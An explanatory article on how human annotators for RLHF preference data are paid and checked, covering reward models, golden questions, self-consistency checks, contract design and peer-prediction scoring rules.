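# Incentives for Human Annotators in Interactive Preference Data Collection

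## How preference data is collected and what annotators are rewarded for

Preference data records which of two or more answers, options or outcomes a person chose, or the words in which a person expressed a wish. Developers train language models on it where no rule or answer key exists, for instance to judge which of two explanations is clearer. The annotators who produce it include contractors at specialist firms such as Scale AI, people who do small jobs on crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and volunteers. An annotator's incentives are what they can gain from the work and the conditions for gaining it. The gain could be an hourly wage, a bonus, points in a game, a place on a leaderboard or the interest of the task itself.

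In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the annotators' choices and then train a language model to write what the reward model scores highly. If a pay rule encourages some habit in annotators, that habit can therefore affect the reward model's scores and, through them, what the language model writes.

### From one comparison to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected preference data, using the standard method. A customer typed a prompt into OpenAI's test interface, and a language model wrote between four and nine replies. One of about 40 contractors then ranked the replies from best to worst. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each comparison became a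 row of data containing the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply.

The reward model reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. What connects such numbers to human choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies to the same prompt, and Δ for the gap r(A) − r(B). The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers A:

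P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that 73 people in 100 will prefer A. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 3 means about 95 in 100 will prefer the higher-scoring reply.

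Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. The penalty for each row is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model gave A a probability of 0.73. If the annotator picked A, the penalty is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the annotator picked B, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push nearly three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change them most, whether the annotator had a good reason or wasn't paying attention.

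The probabilities that reward models assign to annotators' choices can be quite accurate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic project, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked their reward models against held-out choices. Those trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the gap between two replies' scores predicted how often workers would prefer the higher-scoring one. But these choices came from the project's own crowdworkers, so the scores may not predict other people's preferences as well.

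### When the annotator also steers

The InstructGPT contractors mostly judged replies to requests that somebody else had written. Ouyang and colleagues note that a labeler may therefore misread what the user wanted. Interactive collection removes this problem because the annotator converses with a model or another person, so each message affects what follows.

In the Anthropic project, workers wrote a message, chose between two replies and continued the conversation from the one they chose, producing about four comparisons per conversation. The instruction for choosing therefore also shaped which conversations were available for training. Workers collecting helpfulness data picked the more helpful reply, and their conversations tended to improve. Workers doing red-teaming, which means trying to draw bad behaviour out of a model, picked the more harmful reply, and their conversations got worse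 turn by turn. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this difference had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 participants had still more control. They chose their own topics, some deliberately controversial, and rated up to four replies from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface then used only the top-rated model for the rest of the conversation and offered two of its replies at each turn. These later pairs were more alike, and their ratings were closer. A participant who rushed the first turn would spend the rest of the conversation comparing replies from a model they might not have preferred.

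Interaction also gives annotators more ways to respond to incentives. Those who only compare replies can save effort by reading less, while those who also write the prompts can keep them short and easy or end the conversation early. PRISM required at least two turns and asked participants to vary the length up to ten, but the number of conversations drops sharply after the second turn. The drop could mean that participants were doing the minimum or that two turns were enough for most questions, and the turn counts alone don't distinguish these explanations.

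If the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, they may reward the model for agreeing with what they have just said, a form of sycophancy. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the question of whether one person should do both jobs. Splitting them would help, but it would make a live conversation impractical because the next turn depends on which reply the judge chooses.

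A label can express the annotator's own preference or one supplied by the researcher. PRISM asked for participants' own views and gave no guidelines on what a good answer looks like. *CommunityBench* (2026) told annotators to set aside personal bias and judge replies only against a written profile of an online community. Two-person games such as FLIGHTPREF, a flight-booking game from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), assign preferences to players. The researcher then knows the right answer and can compare it with what the player says, which is never possible with real preferences. The drawback is that the player's only stake is in the points, since they won't take the flight.

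### What a project can reward

According to Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, anyone designing a labelling task has to decide between a fixed wage per task and a fixed wage per unit of time. Projects have also tried several other things, alone or in combination:

- Time. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.
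- Items finished. In the Anthropic project, workers on Mechanical Turk earned money per task; they worked much faster than those on Upwork, a freelance site where hourly pay is easy to arrange, and supplied about 80 percent of the data.
- Passed checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose base pay plus a bonus for annotators who pass a test hidden in the work, and ran experiments on Prolific to try the method out.
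- Agreement with others. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that Köpf and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, held back a significant portion of its points until other users had ranked a contribution, and took points away for consensus down-votes.
- The outcome of a joint task. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports bonuses of up to $2.00 for paired players, in tiers set by how close they came to the best possible joint proposal.
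- Rank or recognition. The volunteer project behind *Aya Dataset* (2024) ran a leaderboard, gave certificates and project clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions, and had a bot announce each day's top ten contributors.

Some collection offers no reward at all. Chat applications show ordinary users two replies, or a thumbs-up button, and record what they click.

The official pay rule is seldom annotators' only incentive. Bai and colleagues kept working with a list of "select" workers, so the prospect of more work was also a reward. They chose these workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter by agreement on labels. A worker who understood this had more reason to write interesting messages than to deliberate over which response was better. Per-task pay also lowers hourly earnings when tasks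 take longer. When workers pointed out that one type of model responded more slowly, the researchers raised the rate.

### The effort a buyer cannot see

A company that buys preference comparisons receives the annotators' choices, but it cannot tell from them whether an annotator read both replies or just clicked one. Economists call this moral hazard, where the buyer wants effort but cannot observe it, and the effort is a burden on the worker. Annotators can also produce poor labels without bad intent, because they are exhausted or the task is too hard for them, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The finished model's performance doesn't reveal much about any one annotator's work either. Developers pool each person's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data, so nobody can trace a weak result back to one annotator.

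Liu, Wang and colleagues turn care into a quantity, the commitment level η (the Greek letter eta). It is the share of items an annotator judges with care; on the rest, the annotator in effect flips a coin. If a share p of careful people would choose reply A, then the chance that this annotator chooses A is

η·p + (1 − η)/2

In image labelling, when a photograph plainly shows a cat, p is close to 1. An annotator with η = 0.8 labels 90 percent of such pictures correctly, and a buyer who knows the answers can see the errors in the other 10 percent. For the two explanations of inflation, p = 0.73. Over many pairs like that one, a fully careful annotator chooses the more popular reply 73 percent of the time, and the annotator with η = 0.8 chooses it 68 percent of the time. The careful annotator's other 27 percent of choices reflect an honest minority view, not errors. Where opinion splits evenly,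 both annotators choose each reply half the time, so comparing their labels with other people's cannot distinguish them.

Real preference tasks contain many such pairs. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and a second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77 percent of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language project whose own authors agreed on only 60 percent of a small subset of items. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, reports repeatedly finding pairs so ambiguous or dependent on context that even trained annotators could not confidently name the better reply.

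Bai and colleagues measured about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and called it poor. Pure guessing would give 50 percent. But under the formula for η, two very different explanations fit that number. If every pair had one answer that all careful people accept, the workers must have been guessing on roughly three quarters of the items (η of about 0.26). If opinion typically splits 75 to 25, workers and researchers would agree about 63 percent of the time even if they all took full care. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show where, and a buyer needs to know that to decide whom to pay or dismiss.

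η is a simplification, as its inventors acknowledge. It assumes the same level of care on every item, when people tire and some items are harder than others. It also assumes that careless labels are random. Kaufmann and colleagues describe "satisficing", a term from survey research for taking the quick answer over the considered one, and one form of it is to pick the same option over and over. If the interface shuffles the replies, that does amount to a coin flip. Always picking the longer reply does not, and a reward model can learn it as though it were a preference.

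Automation may be making it harder to check annotators' work. The Skywork team found that language models with tools were more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding questions, where a buyer could most easily have caught a careless annotator. As models take over those questions, people are increasingly left with judgements that can't be checked against a correct answer.

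### How little is public

Outsiders know little about how the largest buyers deal with any of this. In chapter 11 of the textbook, Lambert states that as of 2026 no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. In the accompanying lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says "very few" instead of none. Contracts are part of the reason so little is public. A small order from a data vendor costs around $500,000, and the default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

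Datasets not tied to a leading commercial model are easier to find, and PRISM, OpenAssistant and Community Alignment are all public. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment as the largest open multilingual preference dataset. Its annotators chose among four replies and wrote every prompt after the first turn. The organisers used attention tests and audited the explanations annotators wrote for their choices. Most of the open evidence on incentives therefore comes from research projects, crowdwork sites and volunteers. Vendors' professional workforces, who produce the data for the most popular models, may respond differently. The open questions Lambert lists for the field include whether labels made at work carry over to end users and whether paid and volunteer labels differ.

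There are four main ways to motivate annotators whose effort nobody can see. The first pays a bonus for quality the buyer can check, using either golden questions, whose answers are known with near certainty, or self-consistency checks, which show the annotator the same item twice. The second, peer prediction, scores each person's report against other people's, under rules designed to reward honesty even when no correct answer is known. The third gives both players in a two-player task a shared score, so both gain when they communicate well enough for the task to succeed. The fourth relies on intrinsic motivation and recruits people who find the task interesting, useful or meaningful.

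## Paying for quality that can be checked

Both Liu, Wang and colleagues and Liu, Cai and colleagues make the most detailed case for checking a sample of each annotator's preference labels and paying more if the sample passes. They use the principal-agent model from economics, in which a company (the principal) announces a pay rule and an annotator (the agent) then decides how hard to work. They argue that the company can do almost as well as if it could watch every annotator work, provided the checks are informative and there are enough of them.

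### What the company and the annotator want

The annotator's utility is G(w) − E(η), where w is the payment and η is the commitment level. G(w) is the value the annotator puts on the payment. Each extra dollar adds a little less value than the one before, so the annotator dislikes risk and would take a guaranteed $10 over an even chance of $5 or $15. E(η) is the burden of effort, which rises faster as η approaches 1.

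The company's utility is μ(η) − w. The function μ is the value of the data, which rises with quality but with diminishing returns.

Two constraints limit what the company can do:

- The annotator must accept the contract. Their expected utility has to be at least U₀, which is what they would get by turning the job down.
- The annotator must find the desired effort best. The company can't order anyone to work at η = 0.95; it can only choose a pay rule under which 0.95 gives the annotator a higher expected utility than any other level.

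If the company could see effort, the second constraint would disappear. The company would pay exactly enough to cover the effort and U₀, and pick the η that maximises μ(η) − G⁻¹(E(η) + U₀), where G⁻¹ converts utility back into money. This is the ideal benchmark. In their main simulation, Liu, Wang and colleagues set μ = ½η^0.8, G = 1 − exp(−w), E = 0.18η² and U₀ = 0. The best η is then about 0.94, and the company pays 0.175 for data worth 0.477. Raising η from 0.94 to 1, which is perfect care, would add slightly more to the wage than to the value of the data.

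When effort is hidden, pay has to depend on checks, and the result of a check is partly luck. Careful annotators sometimes fail and careless ones sometimes pass. Annotators who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing that luck, and this premium accounts for most of the gap between the ideal benchmark and what the company can achieve. More informative checks leave less to luck and so shrink the premium. (For an annotator who didn't mind risk at all, there would be no premium, and in theory a single check would do.)

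### Checking against an expert

A company usually checks an annotator's work by having an expert label some of the same items and counting how often their labels match. How much can the company learn about η from a match?

Take one pair of replies, and let p be the share of careful people who prefer reply A. An annotator with commitment level η chooses A with probability ½ + η(p − ½), which is the formula from the previous section rearranged. Let pₑ be the probability that the expert chooses A. If the two people choose independently, they match when both pick A or both pick B, and the sum of those two probabilities simplifies to

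½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Now define c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), and let c̄ be its average over all the items. The agreement rate is then

(1 + c̄η)/2

So c̄ measures how clear the items are to careful people and the expert. It is 1 if every item has an answer that they all accept, and 0 if opinion is evenly split on every item. It can be negative if the expert tends to prefer what most careful people reject.

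For preference data, c̄ can be low. Liu, Wang and colleagues reproduce a pair of replies from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset that answer the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both replies start with simple platforms, move on to medieval canopies and end with adjustable beds. An annotator could read both carefully and still disagree with the expert.

Suppose c̄ = 0.2, roughly its value when careful opinion splits 72 to 28 on every item and the expert is just another careful person. An annotator with η = 0.95 then agrees with the expert 59.5 percent of the time, and one with η = 0.80 agrees 58.0 percent of the time. The company would need about 11,700 expert-checked items to tell these two annotators apart, by a standard sample-size calculation that allows a 5 percent chance of each kind of mistake. If a panel of experts could always identify the more popular reply, c̄ would rise to about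 0.45 and the number of items needed would fall to about 2,000, but each item would take several experts' time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues report smaller numbers from real datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it took between 100 and 500 checked items to bring the combined error rate down to a reasonable level. These figures are a best case because they come from a mathematical lower bound on error, which applies even to a test given the true p for every item, and they assume a careful annotator with η = 1. Checking against a real expert, who supplies only one fallible label per item, would take more items. On a fourth dataset, from Skywork, far fewer items were enough because most of the pairs had a clear winner.

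Checking is expensive even in the best case, because someone who labels 1,000 items a week would need a few hundred of them checked. A company that could afford this might as well have its experts do the labelling, and it would still have to work out how to check the experts.

### Checking annotators against themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose self-consistency checks instead, in which the annotator labels some items twice. Survey designers often use these checks too. They require no expert and don't penalise annotators for unusual tastes, as long as those tastes are stable.

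On items the annotator treats carelessly, the two labels match half the time. On items the annotator treats with care, they match with probability 1 − δ/2. Here δ measures how much a careful person wavers: 0 means that they always repeat their choice, and 1 means that their second choice is unrelated to their first. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η gives

η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

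This has the same form as the expert's formula, with 1 − δ in place of c̄, so the self-check is more informative whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. With δ = 0.1, the annotator with η = 0.95 matches their own earlier label 92.75 percent of the time, and the one with η = 0.80 matches theirs 86 percent of the time. The gap is 6.75 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the expert check, and about 220 repeated items are enough to tell the two annotators apart.

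That result depends on δ being small. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that it should be small and use 0.02 in their main simulations, but they don't measure it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports some relevant data. Ten Prolific participants judged pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT questions, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent when the original preference was strong and 59 percent when it was slight.

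Under the formula, 68 percent agreement means that η(1 − δ) = 0.36. If these people took full care, δ was 0.64. If δ was really 0.1, they took care on only 40 percent of the items. The sample is tiny, and the rating scale included "about the same", so some of the mismatches may have been people switching to a tie rather than reversing their choice. But if δ were as high as 0.64, the company would need about 3,300 repeats instead of 220, which is still fewer than 11,700 but no longer cheap. The weaker agreement on slight preferences also suggests that δ and c̄ are linked, because individuals may waver on the same pairs that divide the public.

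Memory can also make the check less reliable. In the model, perfect memory is an advantage because a careful annotator who remembers what they preferred has a δ of zero, but careless annotators can also remember their random clicks and repeat them. If they recall and repeat half of those clicks, the match rates in the example become 94 and 91 percent, and the number of repeats needed rises from 220 to about 820. Spacing the repeats days apart should help, though it also gives careful people time to change their minds.

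Annotators who follow a simple rule are a worse problem. Swapping the two replies when a pair is repeated will expose someone who always clicks the left-hand one, but someone who always picks the longer reply will match their earlier label every time. The formula would then put this person's η at 1, even though they may not have read either reply. The bonus makes this more likely because it rewards consistency, and following a fixed rule is the easiest way to be consistent. A self-check should therefore not be the only check.

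### Questions with known answers

Golden questions can catch some of these rules, because the company already knows which reply is better. If the answers are certain, c̄ is effectively 1, and an annotator gets (1 + η)/2 of the questions right. The table below compares the three checks at the same 5 percent error rates.

| Check | Pass rate at η = 0.95 | Pass rate at η = 0.80 | Items needed to tell them apart |
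|---|---|---|---|
| Match with one expert (c̄ = 0.2) | 59.5% | 58.0% | about 11,700 |
| Match with own earlier label (δ = 0.1) | 92.75% | 86.0% | about 220 |
| Golden question (answer certain) | 97.5% | 90.0% | about 100 |

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their model. The answers should be close to certain, and the questions should look like the rest of the work so that annotators don't reserve their effort for them. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, partly because annotators can more easily defeat a small set.

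The company finds such questions in bulk with an existing reward model, which estimates the probability p̂ that people would prefer the first reply. The certainty score is 2 × |½ − p̂|, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete confidence. The company ranks its items by this score and takes the top ones, and human experts remove any bad choices. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the items in its most confident tenth. Two smaller reward models gave similar results.

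This method is circular. If the reward model has learned to favour long replies, its most confident items will tend to be ones where the longer reply won, and an annotator who always picks the longer reply will do well on them. Human review is therefore important, and reviewers should include questions whose correct answer is the shorter reply.

The golden questions may also be too easy. Careless annotators may skim the replies instead of guessing, and skimming may be enough to see that one reply explains how to commit a crime and the other refuses, but not to see which of two explanations contains a subtle mistake. Their scores on the golden questions would then overstate how careful they are on harder items, which are the ones the company most needs people for.

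Golden questions can also penalize annotators for honest minority views. Suppose 95 of every 100 careful people give the official answer to each question, and dissent is random. A careful annotator would then match all 20 official answers on a 20-question test only 36 percent of the time, so a bonus for a perfect score would be unfair and the company should allow a few misses. But dissent is often not random. An annotator whose views on safety differ from the majority's could miss most of the safety questions, and allowing a few misses won't protect them.

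Some kinds of work may have hardly any questions with near-certain answers. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that human judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 40.0 percent on prompts tailored to a particular user. The second figure comes from very few items and has a very wide margin of error, and the judges had to imagine the preferences of someone they might not resemble. Still, it suggests that the two criteria conflict in personalised work, where a question with an answer everyone accepts may look out of place.

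Using both golden questions and repeated questions is better than using either alone. An annotator who fails golden questions and contradicts themselves on repeats is probably careless. One who fails golden questions but answers repeats consistently may hold a minority view or be following a lazy rule. The company should look at that person's choices, or ask for reasons, before withholding any money.

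### Pass/fail bonuses and pay in proportion

A company that checks annotators' work must decide how the results affect pay. A pass/fail contract pays a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the annotator passes at least k of n checks. A linear contract pays a base wage plus an amount proportional to the share of checks passed. Pass/fail bonuses are popular because they are easy to explain. According to both papers, however, each additional check benefits the company less and less under a pass/fail contract.

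Suppose a company offers a $10 bonus to anyone whose labels match on at least 90 percent of repeated items, with δ = 0.1 as before. An annotator working at η = 0.95 considers easing off to 0.93. With 100 repeats, this lowers their chance of getting the bonus from 89 to 81 percent, which costs them 80 cents on average. With 1,000 repeats, luck matters much less, and the chance falls only from just under 100 percent to about 98 percent, an average loss of about 16 cents. The loss is smaller because the annotator was well above the threshold and had been doing more work than the bonus required.

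Annotators will therefore reduce their effort until the saving no longer makes up for the added risk of failing. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that this point lies above the bar by a distance proportional to √(log n / n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the company raises the bar, annotators will settle just above the new one. Because they always stay close to the bar, they fail by bad luck more often than a company would expect from the number of checks, and it has to keep compensating them for that risk.

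The shortfall from the ideal benchmark therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The economists Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found that it shrinks exponentially, which is far faster, but they assumed that workers choose from a fixed list of effort levels. Under that assumption, anyone who slacks has to slack by a noticeable amount, and many checks will catch them. Real annotators can read slightly less carefully, so the newer result seems more relevant to them.

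Under a linear contract, extra care raises expected pay by the same amount whether the annotator is doing well or badly, so there is no threshold that annotators can aim to just clear. As the number of checks n grows, luck averages out and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no other pay rule can make it shrink at a faster rate.

A company that now makes 100 checks per annotator and wants to halve its shortfall would need about 200 with a linear contract and about 320 with a pass/fail one. To cut the shortfall to a tenth, it would need about 1,000 with a linear contract and about 5,400 with a pass/fail one. These estimates are accurate only if the formulas for large n already hold at 100 checks. They also compare each contract only with itself, so they don't show which contract is better when a company can pay for 30 checks.

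The type of check also matters, especially under linear contracts. One check carries c²/(1 − c²η²) of information about η, where c is c̄ for an expert check and 1 − δ for a self-check. With the numbers from the example, near η = 0.95, a self-check carries about 70 times as much information as an expert check. For the same number of checks, the shortfall with self-checks is therefore about 70 times smaller under a linear contract and 8 to 9 times smaller under a pass/fail one. In simulations, self-checks had the largest advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close calls, and a much smaller one on datasets with fewer close calls.

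Linear contracts reward random guessing, a serious weakness that the rates don't reflect. Someone who flips a coin on every item still matches their earlier labels half the time, so if pay is proportional to matches, they get 54 percent of what the annotator with η = 0.95 earns. The theory can deal with this by setting the base wage below zero, so that a coin-flipper owes money. The simulations allow negative base wages, but no crowdwork site would. If pay has a floor, the company has to overpay everyone to keep the reward for extra care strong enough, whereas a pass/fail bonus can give the coin-flipper nothing beyond the base wage. A sensible compromise might be to pay in proportion to matches above some minimum, such as 75 percent.

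Liu, Cai and colleagues give another reason to favour pass/fail, which is that a clear bar lets the company predict roughly how much effort annotators will make, while a linear contract gives it less control.

The company needs to know how annotators value money and effort to set the bonus, but it usually doesn't know this. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest offering a few different contracts over repeated rounds and learning from the results. This would work if annotators' attitudes stayed the same from round to round, as the method assumes.

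### What 90 annotators did

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested golden questions with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer reply in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were golden questions. Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus worth half that amount by getting both golden questions right. The instructions mentioned the bonus and warned that the golden questions would look similar to the others.

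Half of the participants got real golden questions, the two pairs a reward model was most certain about, with estimated probabilities above 0.9999. The other half got the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select, as surveys often do. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could use accuracy on them to measure how carefully people had worked.

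| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real golden questions better identify good annotators. The result points in that direction, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by about 4 points, and each person answered only seven ordinary questions. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points even if equal numbers of people passed and failed, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

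The researchers also suggest that real golden questions may do more to encourage careful work, but the experiment can't show this because everyone was eligible for the same bonus. People who were careful anyway would pass the golden questions and also do well on the other seven, which would produce the same gaps even if the bonus had no effect. To find out whether the bonus raises effort, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to work without it and then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who failed the golden questions.

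Sorting annotators is useful in itself, since a company can invite the good ones back or give their labels more weight. But two questions aren't enough to sort them very well. A person who guesses has a 25 percent chance of passing both, and a person with η = 0.80 has an 81 percent chance. The people who failed still got more than 80 percent of the other questions right, so they weren't just guessing. Some of them may have been reasonably careful and made one mistake.

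### When annotators can ask an AI

All of these checks rely on a correct label being evidence of human effort, but it is weaker evidence when annotators start from an AI's suggestion. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses the case where an annotator sees an AI's proposed label and can either accept it or check it.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, and checking an item properly takes effort the annotator values at 5 cents. Checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 99 to 100 percent. To make checking worthwhile, the company would have to pay $5 for each correct answer, and an annotator who accepted every suggestion without reading it would still earn $4.95 per item on average. If the AI were wrong on 1 item in 1,000, the company would have to pay $50 for each correct answer.

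Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that depends only on accuracy, and rises with it, has to grow without limit as the AI improves. More elaborate rules therefore don't solve this problem, although under some of them the payment may grow much more slowly than in the example. The proof covers bonuses for golden questions and payment for agreeing with other annotators.

Their remedy is for the company to deliberately show a wrong AI suggestion on a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus to annotators who correct it. If 1 task in 10 has a planted error, a 50-cent bonus gives the annotator an expected 5 cents for checking each task, no matter how accurate the AI is on the rest. The company can make the errors itself or reuse real ones that earlier annotators caught, but they have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes, or annotators may learn to tell which errors are planted.

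Golden questions in preference data may not catch annotators who paste them into a chatbot, which many can do because they work on their own computers. Liu, Cai and colleagues' method picks the questions that are easiest for a reward model. A chatbot will probably get those right too, so an annotator who copies its answers would collect the bonus. To catch that annotator, the company would need questions that people answer reliably and AI systems get wrong. Such questions are hard to find when the task is to choose the better of two good replies.

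## Paying for agreement when no answer is known to be right

When nobody knows the right answer, a buyer cannot use golden questions but can base an annotator's pay on how their answers relate to other people's. It is hard to find a payment rule that pays more for an honest answer than for a merely popular one.

### Two strangers and a picture

Output agreement, the simplest such rule, rewards two people when they give the same answer. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) presents the best-known example, the ESP Game. The game paired strangers at random, showed both the same picture and let each type guesses that the other couldn't see. Once both had typed the same word, they scored points and moved on to the next picture, with two and a half minutes to get through 15. The picture was all the players had in common, so the easiest way to match was to type what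 was in it, even though nobody had asked them to describe it.

People played for fun, and in four months 13,630 of them produced nearly 1.3 million labels. Fifteen people who had never played then looked at 20 of the pictures and their labels. They said they would use about 85 percent of the labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that fewer than 2 percent were unrelated to the picture.

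Many of these accurate labels were too obvious to be of much use. A player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is much more likely to type "tree" or "green". Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, demonstrated the problem with a program that played Google's version of the game without using the picture. Its only input was the taboo words, which are labels that earlier pairs had agreed on and that players can no longer enter. From these it guessed what people usually add. It matched its human partner on 69 percent of all pictures, and on 81 percent of those with at least one taboo word. Google already awarded 50 to 150 points depending on how specific a label was, but Robertson and colleagues found that these scores were only weakly related to how rare the words were.

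Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, show that the scoring rule encourages obvious labels. In their model, a player who makes little effort thinks only of the most common words that fit the picture, while a player who makes more effort draws on all the words that fit. Each player then chooses the order in which to type their words. If every match earns the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type the most common words first, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. Low effort is the best choice even if the partner is working hard. If players instead care most about matching on rare words, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium. High effort can also become an equilibrium, for instance when each rarer word is worth a fixed number of extra points.

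Players could also agree without looking at the picture. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that a large group might decide to type "a" for every picture. The researchers started games only every 30 seconds so that friends couldn't log in together and get paired. If players suddenly began to agree much faster, the server could match them with recordings of earlier games instead of with each other.

Annotators who compare two replies could always agree without reading them if they all clicked the left-hand reply. If they read carefully and opinion splits 73 to 27, two of them agree only about 61 percent of the time.

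### Correcting for popularity

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction, which treats each label as a bet on what another person will say. Suppose annotators label replies as harmful or harmless, and harmful ones are rare. Someone who finds a reply harmful expects 40 percent of other people to call it harmful, while someone who finds it harmless expects only 10 percent to do so. Under output agreement, which pays annotators for matching labels, the person who noticed the harm should still answer "harmless", because that has a 60 percent chance of matching and "harmful" has only 40.

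Peer prediction converts the label "harmful" into a forecast that another annotator will say "harmful" with probability 0.4, and the label "harmless" into a forecast of 0.1. The buyer then scores the forecast against a random peer's label using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when the forecast matches what they believe. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) uses a version of one such rule, the Brier score, in which a perfect forecast scores 1. Under this version, the person who noticed the harm expects a score of 0.52 for answering "harmful" and 0.34 for answering "harmless".

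But suppose everyone labels everything harmless. Each then scores 0.98, compared with an average of 0.78 when everyone is honest, and nobody can do better by being the only honest one. Kong and colleagues prove that for questions with two possible answers, the buyer can generally choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that everyone being honest pays more than any other equilibrium. The buyer still has to know figures like the 40 and 10 percent in advance.

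In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks each person to give an answer and predict how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted. If 30 percent choose reply B when the group predicted 20 percent, choosing B pays well even though most people chose A.

Answering honestly is the best strategy under this rule because people treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. Those who prefer B tend to think B is more popular than the crowd realises, even if they know they are in the minority. However, the method requires an extra question for every item. Kong and colleagues point out that its guarantee assumes infinitely many respondents, whereas a pair of chatbot replies may get only a few labels.

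In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule that uses only the labels. It takes two annotators and two tasks and pays

(1 if their labels on the same task match) − (1 if one person's label on this task matches the other's label on a different task)

Annotators who always say "harmless" match as often on different replies as on the same one, so they earn nothing. In the example above, honest annotators match 83 percent of the time on the same reply and 76 percent of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.07 on average. Subtracting the second rate from the first removes the agreement that comes from "harmless" being the usual answer.

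The rule assumes that tasks are interchangeable and unrelated, but comparisons aren't. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C.

### The bonus-penalty mechanism

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make use of this connection between comparisons. Suppose an annotator compares reply A with reply B. The buyer picks a third reply, C, and finds two other annotators. The "bonus peer" has compared C with B, and the "penalty peer" has compared C with A. Each report counts as +1 if the person preferred the reply named first and −1 if they preferred the other. Let x be the annotator's report, y the bonus peer's and z the penalty peer's. The annotator's pay is

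x·y − x·z

which is always 2, 0 or −2. An annotator who chose A gains if the bonus peer thought C was better than B, and loses if the penalty peer thought C was better than A. Someone who prefers A to B has reason to think that A is good and B is weak, and therefore that C is more likely to beat B than to beat A.

No two people have to judge the same pair, but the buyer must make sure that every comparison has a suitable C. This may mean collecting more comparisons, which in the worst case makes the set six times as large.

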